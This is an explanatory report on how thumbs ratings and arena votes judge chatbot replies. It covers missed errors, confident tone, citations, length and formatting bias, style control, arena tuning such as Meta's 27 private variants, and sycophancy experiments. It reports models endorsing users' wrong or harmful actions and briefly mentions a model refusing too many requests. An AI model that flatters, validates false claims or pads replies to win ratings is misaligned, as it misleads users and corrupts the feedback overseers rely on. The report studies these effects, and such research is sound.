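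Chen and colleagues point out that an absolute label used for training reflects users' standards at the time they gave it. Users might have accepted a reply in 2023 but rejected the same reply in 2024, so a company that pools both years' labels mixes two standards. That mixing would be a problem if the company wanted a fixed measure of quality, but the newer labels would be the better guide to what users want now.

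### Whether people notice wrong answers

If voters became harsher because they had learned to spot more errors, their ratings would have become more informative. Experiments where researchers know which replies are right give little reason to expect raters to spot most errors.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large experiment to a thumbs rating. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one question and one reply, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the replies were wrong, some of them badly. One recommended watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily where the correct reply gave 100 mg. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before answering survey questions about it.

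On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct replies at 3.78 on average and of wrong ones at 3.63. Their overall impressions of the chatbot differed even less. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a person who saw a correct reply would have had a better impression than a person who saw a wrong one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the reply was right and asked again, that figure rose to about 95%.

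Participants cared about correctness once they were told whether a reply was right. Before that, they either couldn't tell or hadn't tried to. Real users might check more carefully, since the participants hadn't asked the question themselves and the answer didn't affect them. But real users often ask because they don't know the answer, and in ordinary use no second screen tells them whether the reply was right.

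Older studies found similar results. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that a model's answer was correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These models are now old, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models often got wrong. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found that people were overconfident when they misjudged whether a claim was true.

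Raters can agree with wrong answers more often than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an answer without explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot, and they warn against generalising from the result. Still, ratings may follow the same pattern where a common mistake sounds more plausible than the truth. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more did worse when its answer was wrong, so a thumbs-up from a trusting user may be weaker evidence of correctness than one from a sceptic.

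### Confident wording, explanations and citations

A rater who cannot check a claim has to judge it by other signs, such as confident wording. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the reply was assertive. Separate crowdworkers gave the same replies overall scores, which rose strongly with assertiveness.

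In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. They also included some replies written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although a reply's facts don't depend on the question. The crowdworkers' general impression of a reply seems to have influenced which faults they saw in it.

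A newer experiment supports the finding about tone, with some qualifications. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral judgment each, which a model had made about a picture and a short story, along with the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 50.4% of hedged ones. Both rates are well below the average for flawed explanations, so they evidently include the sound ones. Part of the difference may therefore be that participants raised fewer false alarms about confident wording.

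| Reasoning in the explanation | Participants who reported an error |
| --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A step missing | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Park and colleagues suggest that readers have nothing to point to when a step is missing, and some may have thought the step too obvious to mention. People who overlooked an error trusted the model almost as much as people who read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 7), while people who caught one rated their trust at 1.99. All participants answered a direct question about errors, which people clicking a thumbs button don't get. In the furious email example, the employee would be more likely to notice that the assistant had contradicted itself than that it had left out an exception in the company's policy.

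Warren and colleagues tested stated confidence more directly by randomly adding signs of high or low confidence to replies. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being correct did. But stated confidence can help people judge answers if it matches the model's chances of being right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when "I am not sure" appeared on answers to which the model had given a low probability.

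In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged a model's answers to critical-thinking questions. They correctly rejected wrong answers about 25% of the time when the text was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. The study included only seven wrong answers, so each percentage rests on a few questions, and some errors may just have been easier to see. *Trust Me on This* (2026) compared paired replies and found that many participants placed more trust in the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

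Citations give users something to check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment with 303 people who typed in their own questions. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the relevant links were replaced with links from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and trust was lower when they checked. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, since sceptical people may check more.

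Arena votes show the same weakness. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of replies from models that search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations predicted winning votes with a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones with a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. These are correlations, and replies with many citations may have been better in other ways.

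Expert voters with the sources at hand are less impressed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. With other features held equal, a reply with many more citations than its rival was slightly less likely to win, while a greater variety of sources slightly helped. In a second set of 169 comparisons, annotators with doctoral training penalised replies whose citations did not match the reference list. Such a mismatch is visible on the page, so it is easier to notice than a real source that fails to support a claim. The analysis does not show whether the voters' response to citation numbers was due to their expertise, their access to the sources or the type of question.

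### When the user can test the reply

Users can easily detect the errors in some replies. A user who asks for a short program can run it, and if it crashes, she knows at once that something is wrong. She is then like Warren and colleagues' participants, who had very different impressions of right and wrong replies after they learned the truth.

Ratings could distinguish correct code from wrong code much better when users run the code before rating it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 800 of 1,000 coding replies are correct and that everyone rates. Users who only read the code before rating give a thumbs-up to 75% of the correct replies and 70% of the wrong ones. Users who run it first give a thumbs-up to 90% of the correct replies and 20% of the wrong ones.

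| When users rate | Positive share | Thumbs-ups on correct code | Thumbs-downs on wrong code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After reading | 74% | 81% | 23% |
| After running | 76% | 95% | 67% |

The shares of positive ratings are almost the same, so a company could not tell from them whether users rated the code after reading it or after running it. A thumbs-up after reading is almno evidence that the code is correct, because 80% of all the replies were correct. After a test run, a thumbs-up is good evidence that the code works, and a thumbs-down is a useful sign that it doesn't.

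Whether people check an answer does not depend only on the subject of the question. In a 2023 study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, yet people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attribute this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. The physics problem in Warren and colleagues' experiment required only dividing 4 by 2, but the wrong reply multiplied the numbers and gave 8. Even so, there was no clear evidence that participants who saw a sign of confidence told right replies from wrong ones better in physics than in gardening or medicine. They were more sceptical of medical replies, which lowers the ratings of both correct and incorrect medical advice.

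Miroyan and colleagues found that arena votes differed by task. They entered the same model with and without web search on the ordinary arena and hid the citations so that links could not sway the vote. Neither version had a clear lead overall, but voters preferred the version with search on requests to look up a fact. That version usually gave more precise dates, names and figures. Voters may have recognised better information, and they may also have rewarded precision they did not check.

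A user's test of a reply covers only the cases she tries. A spreadsheet formula can give the right total and then fail when someone adds a row, and a program can work on one file while leaving private data exposed. If she clicks thumbs-up after the first success, her rating is good evidence about that case and much weaker evidence about cases she didn't try.

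## Length and formatting in pairwise votes

Visitors to an arena often cannot quickly test either reply, but they can see at a glance which is longer and which has headings, bold text and lists. Longer and more heavily formatted replies tend to win, and several arenas now adjust their rankings for this. It is still unclear whether the adjustment removes a bias or penalises good answers.

### How votes become a ranking

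Arena visitors don't vote on every possible pair of models, and some models face stronger opponents than others, so ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. A program looks for the set of scores, one per model, that makes the recorded votes as probable as possible.

Suppose model A wins two of every three votes against B, and B wins two of every three against C. The odds are 2 to 1 in both cases. The formula multiplies them and predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A against C, or an 80% win rate, even if nobody has compared the two.

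Arenas usually publish scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Chiang and colleagues rank each model by counting the models that are clearly better, meaning that their whole margin of error lies above its own, and adding one. Several models can therefore share a rank.

Some analyses drop votes without a winner, and others count a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Under either rule, the ranking can't reflect the rise in voters' standards.

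### Adding length and formatting to the equation

In July 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini came out near the top of Chatbot Arena, above models that most experts considered stronger. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, examines the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reports that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

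LMSYS, the group that then ran the arena, responded with style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds the differences in style between the two replies to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right)}}$$

- $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two models, as before.
- $f$ is a feature of style, such as length or the number of bold phrases, and $\sum_f$ adds up the contributions of all the features.
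- $\Delta_f$ is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B. The unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two replies.
- $\gamma_f$ is the weight of the feature, which the program estimates from the votes together with the scores.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and its replies are always one standard deviation longer. If length has a weight of 0.25, subtracting its estimated effect leaves a difference in scores that corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. The program can estimate the weight because the same models are compared many times with replies of varying length.

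Researchers often report a weight as a change in the odds, which is $e^{\gamma_f} - 1$. A feature that raises the odds by 19% turns even odds into odds of 1.19 to 1, so the favoured reply wins 1.19 of every 2.19 votes, or about 54%.

LMSYS controlled for length and for three kinds of markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, which would turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. None of the markdown features had a weight above 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists more than tripled, from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer replies contain more lists and the weight of lists then included some of the effect of length.

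With all four features in the equation, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. This analysis didn't include refusals, which Interconnects had also noticed. The arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena.ai, has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

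### Votes on the French arena Compar:IA

The most detailed recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026). They examined 137,293 votes on French-language conversations from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, leaving out ties. Because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, they reconstructed the text that each user could see when voting.

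They first measured five formatting features, then added length and several measures of language. One of these was vocabulary variety, the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words. Long replies repeat more words than short ones, so taking this share across the whole text would penalise length. The moving window largely avoids this.

| Change in the odds of winning, per standard deviation | Feature on its own | All formatting features together | Length and language added |
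| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Most of these effects shrink as the equation includes more features. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some replies lacked a language measurement, but this doesn't explain the drop for bold text. On exactly the same votes, the increase in odds for bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when the extra features were added. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to about 53%.

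Zilinskas and colleagues caution against treating the figure for any single feature as the effect of adding that feature to a reply. For example, replies with many lists also tend to be long and contain bold text, so the program has to divide the credit for a win among those features. The links with winning held up best for bold text and vocabulary variety. Vocabulary variety was almost unrelated to length, but it may partly reflect technical terms and other words specific to a topic.

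Among replies below the median length, an extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer replies. This may be because short replies often leave something out, while more text adds little to an already long one. Bold text was most strongly associated with winning in requests for advice, at +38.9%, and showed no clear link in translation. The task labels came from simple keyword rules that nobody had validated, so the differences between tasks are only suggestive.

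Bold text was also much less closely linked with winning in longer conversations. It raised the odds by 30.1% when users voted after a single exchange, but by only 7.4% after several. These figures come from the equation with formatting features only, and they fall to 15.8% and 3.1% when length and language are included. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that voters rely less on visible structure once they have seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits.

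The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. When many models have similar scores, small effects on single votes can change a model's rank by many places.

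### Longer answers in RSI Arena

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat assistant from the same base model, and people at a conference and online compared the assistants' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

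The 72% isn't adjusted for which models wrote the answers, and some of the weakest models wrote very short ones. The lowest-rated model's median answer was 473 characters, and about a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters, or roughly two sentences. Voters who rejected such an answer may have done so because it gave too little information, rather than because they preferred length itself.

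When Huang and colleagues included the models' scores and the formatting features in the equation, length had a weight of 0.17, with a margin of error that included zero. Lists and bold text had larger weights. In a second round of voting, on retrained versions of the models, the weight of length was 0.39 and that of bold text was about zero. Visible style was associated with winning in both rounds, but the rounds differed in which features mattered. The ratings used only about 800 votes in the first round and 1,100 in the second, so some of this difference may be noise.

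*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of replies in several languages, found that people slightly favoured the longer reply, but less so when it was more than 100 words longer. It suggests that some of the longest replies may have contained gibberish, since models at the time were weak in those languages.

### Bias or part of a good answer

These results could mean that voters reward length and bold text for their own sake, in which case style control removes a bias. They could instead mean that better answers tend to be longer and better organised, in which case style control removes credit for part of what makes them better.

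If a model habitually gives fuller advice than its competitors, style control may attribute part of its success to length and lower its score. For example, one reply to the employee with the furious email tells her to send it. Another suggests waiting a day, cutting the second paragraph and asking for a meeting, and explains why. Even if voters prefer the second reply entirely for its advice, length will predict their votes because that reply is also longer.

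LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024. One of its examples was a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a similar argument about comparisons judged by a language model, saying that longer responses win because they contain more information.

If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven capability benchmarks. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of their models. Its rank correlation with the raw ranking was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation fell to 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and to 0.64 after also controlling for length and language.

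Controlling for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, but every difference was small enough to be due to chance. There is therefore no evidence that the adjusted ranking tracks capability better, and no firm evidence that it tracks it worse. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3, the model that moved most on the live leaderboard, because the index had no matching version of it.

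Benchmarks alone couldn't settle the dispute. A benchmark in graduate-level science scores whether the final answer is right, not whether the layout helps a reader find it quickly. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of educational material, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average. If bold text does the same in a chat reply, it can make the answer more helpful even when the model is no more capable.

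### Experiments that change the style

To test whether style itself sways people, researchers need to change it while keeping the content the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, they had a language model rewrite an answer to make it longer or to use lists, then rewrite that version to undo the change. They compared the two rewrites because the model's other habits could have affected a comparison between an original and a rewrite. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

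Reward models scored the version with lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. When the versions differed in length, reward models scored the longer one higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people often ranked the two differently. A company that trains on a reward model may therefore get longer replies than its users want.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of lists on ordinary votes, because its instructions asked participants to pay close attention to content and formatting, and each pair differed mainly in one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined existing human comparisons, in which people chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. Those replies also differed in other ways, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

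The longer versions also didn't always have the same content as the short ones. In the paper's example, the short answer recommends regular exercise for the heart, muscles and stress. The longer one is wordier, but it also mentions jogging, cycling and at least 30 minutes a day, which a reader might reasonably want to know. It's much easier to add bullet points without adding information than to lengthen a text without adding any.

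Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested how length affects practising attorneys' judgments. They had Claude write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better version was nearly always the longer one. They then had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 pairs again, with a longer version of the weaker document. If the better document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400.

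The attorneys originally chose the better document 70.3% of the time, but only 43.7% of the time when the weaker one was longer. If length helped the better document in the first case as much as it hurt it in the second, the attorneys would choose the better of two equally long documents 57% of the time, the midpoint. On that assumption, about two-thirds of the better document's original advantage over 50% was linked to length.

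Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't isolate a bias, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis. They asked the model to write a new document of a given length instead of padding the weaker one with empty phrases, so the content changed too, and the attorneys may well have preferred a document that was more useful. Still, the result shows that even experts judging work in their own field can reverse their preference when the lengths change.

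In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji instead added deliberate flaws to answers. Raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This fits the earlier evidence that people miss errors they haven't checked for, since a false claim may be harder to recognise than a short answer.

A cleaner experiment would show some voters a reply with bold text and others the same words without it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues now recommend them to arenas. They predict that adding or removing cues like bold text would change votes more after a single exchange than in a longer conversation. These trials would not settle the whole dispute, because bold text might win votes by looking professional or by helping people find the answer. To tell these apart, researchers would also have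 to test whether readers of the formatted version understood it better or used it more successfully.

### Models tuned for an arena

Companies can use a high arena ranking for publicity, so they have a reason to give voters what they like. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place on LMArena. Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the one people could download. It wrote long, chatty replies with many emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and the downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

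Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the arena shortly before the release. A company that tests many variants and publishes the best result can find the variant that voters prefer, but it can also benefit from luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

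To show that this could happen in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes in the arena.

The researchers also tested what a company could gain from the arena's data by training three versions of a model, identical except for the share of training examples that came from arena battles. On ArenaHard, a test made of difficult arena prompts, the version with no arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

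Singh and colleagues think this suggests that training on arena data helps mainly in the arena. They may be right, but arena prompts are also real requests, so learning to answer them better may be a real improvement. A language model, rather than people, picked the winners on ArenaHard. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges respond to length differently than people do, so the gain among human voters could be smaller or larger.

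LMArena disputed the findings and said the paper contained factual errors. It said it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024, and that one company's decision to submit more models didn't mean the arena had treated another unfairly. It also argued that showing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense. That is a reasonable case for keeping unreleased models off the leaderboard, but readers who don't know how many variants a company tried can't tell how much luck may have contributed to its published score.

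The second stage of RSI Arena shows more directly what can happen when developers use votes for training. Huang and colleagues gave each agent its own model's battles, including the votes, and three more days to improve the model. They didn't tell the agents that longer answers tended to win. The agent with the lowest-rated model increased the model's median answer length from 61 tokens to 508 (a token is a word or part of a word). With style control, the model's rating rose from 207 points below a fixed reference model to 35 below.

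Most of that improvement remains after adjusting for length, which suggests that the longer answers were also better. By contrast, the median answer from the model trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed level with the reference model. Another model gained 98 points with answers about as long as before. Training on votes raised human ratings for most of the ten models, but changes in ratings had no clear relation to changes on benchmarks.

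### From votes to thumbs ratings

If longer replies win votes mainly because voters see them beside shorter ones, length should matter less for thumbs ratings, since the employee can't see that another model would have written twice as much. The effect of formatting may carry over better, because she can see headings and a bold warning without a second reply for comparison. No study described here tested either prediction on thumbs ratings.

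The nearest evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people scored replies one by one from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these scores in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. Participants first said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely related to their scores as the text features the researchers chose to represent those qualities. So style can matter even when people score replies separately. But each prompt usually had about four replies, so participants could compare them, which people can't do when they give a thumbs rating to a single reply.

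People also differed in how much they liked length. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Some users can therefore dislike long replies even when users prefer them on average. If the two groups click at different rates, a company's thumbs ratings could favour either group's preference, regardless of what most users want.

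Training on positive reactions doesn't have to make replies longer. When Han and colleagues trained a Meta model to get more heart reactions, the length of its replies hardly changed. Users can thank a short reply with a heart as easily as a long one, so this result doesn't show how length would affect thumbs ratings. To find out, a company could randomly vary the formatting or length of replies in its own product and count thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs per reply.

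## Agreement, praise and warmth

Users can see headings and bold text at a glance, but they have to read a reply to find out whether it takes their side. The reply the employee rated took the employee's side throughout. Researchers call a reply sycophantic when it agrees with, validates or praises the user more than the facts warrant. The term covers at least four features, and a user might like one without liking the others.

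| Feature | How it might appear in a reply to the employee |
| --- | --- |
| Agreeing with a claim | Yes, company policy forbids this rota |
| Endorsing an action | You should send the email |
| Praising the person | You stand up for yourself better than most people do |
| Using a warm tone | That sounds exhausting, and I'm sorry you're dealing with it |

Agreeing with a true claim or endorsing a sensible plan isn't a fault. An assistant can also be warm while giving bad news. It could sympathise with the employee about her weekends, then tell her that the policy contains no such rule and that the email should wait a day. Many studies vary two or three of these features together, so people who prefer "sycophantic" replies in one study may be responding to something different from people in another.

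### Matching the user's beliefs

Much of the later research responds to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or a better match for the user's beliefs. From these comparisons they predicted the crowdworkers' choices, using an equation like the one for style control but without a score for each model. Each feature counted as 1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B had more, and 0 if they were level. The equation correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices they had held back, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

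No single feature had a large effect. The strongest raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% (a weight of 0.24), and a reply that was stronger on two such features would win about 62% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked above it. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win.

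This feature is the closest of the four in the table to agreeing with a claim, but it is broader. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", whether stated or implied. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, a lentil recipe matches her preferences better than a beef stew, but suggesting it isn't sycophantic. Empathy, friendliness and politeness were separate features, so warmth probably doesn't explain the result.

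In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from well known to obscure, and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user and was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, according to a preference model. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, tended to choose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

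These crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, so they had no pride at stake. Their errors therefore show how hard it is to spot a well-argued falsehood, not how much people enjoy hearing that they are right. Both affect a user who holds the misconception herself.

### Agreement with true and false claims

Later work confirmed that preferred replies agree with users somewhat more often, but found that much of this agreement is appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other sets of human choices. They used a language model to rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to classify the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or other. On a test set, the model's labels for whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers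 92% of the time.

| Dataset and who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors with their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

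When one reply was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Unlike the 2023 analysis, these figures don't control for length or other features, so some of the difference may not be due to agreement.

The results look quite different when the claims are grouped by validity. The next table gives the same difference, in percentage points, for four kinds of claim.

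| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People should prefer a reply that accepts a valid claim, so the first two rows are not a concern. The arena result in the last row is more troubling. When users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, arena voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, the largest difference in the table. Crowdworkers favoured it only slightly, and the Community Alignment annotators tended to prefer the less validating reply.

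Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three settings led people to judge in different roles. Arena visitors pick the reply they like, while Community Alignment annotators may be thinking more explicitly about values. People who click thumbs are in a similar role to arena visitors, because they ask their own questions and get no instructions. If the employee claims that her manager deserves a public dressing-down, the arena result is probably the best guide to how she will rate a reply that agrees. But it comes from votes rather than thumbs ratings, and many arena visitors type prompts to test the models rather than to get help.

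Even if raters clearly preferred agreement, that wouldn't show that their ratings made assistants sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of the models' sycophancy was there before any training on preferences.

### Endorsing what the user did

The employee mainly asked whether to send the email, so the most relevant experiments are those on endorsing an action. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three of them, along with a survey of how often models endorse what users do. Their 2025 preprint of the same title included two of the three experiments.

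The survey covered 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models. All 11 are now well behind the best available. The researchers gave them 11,587 prompts of three kinds and had a language model mark whether each reply explicitly affirmed the user's action, explicitly disapproved of it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the share of replies that affirmed the action, excluding those that did neither.

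| Prompts | Average endorsement by models | Endorsement by humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,027 requests for advice | 48% above the human rate | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 47% | – |

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 48% and 49% appear to be percentage points, since the paper's chart shows differences from the human rate, and a percentage increase from a rate of zero is undefined. For a typical model, only 885 replies to the requests for advice took an explicit side. Most replies to the harmful plans also took no side, so the figures don't mean that models endorsed half of those plans.

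The experiments then tested how endorsement affects people. In the first two, 1,605 American participants imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or disapproved of it. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the other, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

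In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an assistant over eight turns. Some got a sycophantic assistant, which endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models did, and the others got a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, all participants rated the assistant and their own position in the conflict. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

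| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
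| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. Both experiments in the preprint found 9%, so the 15% comes from the experiment the researchers added later, which varied the source. In the live chats, participants with the sycophantic assistant felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They were also 13% more inclined to use the assistant again.

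A 9% increase in the average rating could make a noticeable difference to thumbs ratings. In the live chats, the sycophantic assistant's average was 0.46 points, or 9%, higher, which implies an average of about 5.1 for the non-sycophantic one. The paper's margin of error implies that individual ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, and every user gave a thumbs-up for scores above the midpoint of 4 and a thumbs-down otherwise, about 78% of thumbs ratings would be positive for the non-sycophantic assistant and 87% for the sycophantic one.

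These shares are only illustrative, because no participant saw a thumbs button. The calculation also shows that most people would give a thumbs-up to an assistant that disagreed with them. Its average rating was 5.1 out of 7, which is good for an assistant that had just told people they behaved badly.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so their results could reflect a reward for endorsement or a penalty for disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Even if the employee rates an endorsing reply higher than a disapproving one, a reply that lists the likely consequences of sending the email might rate as high as either, or higher.

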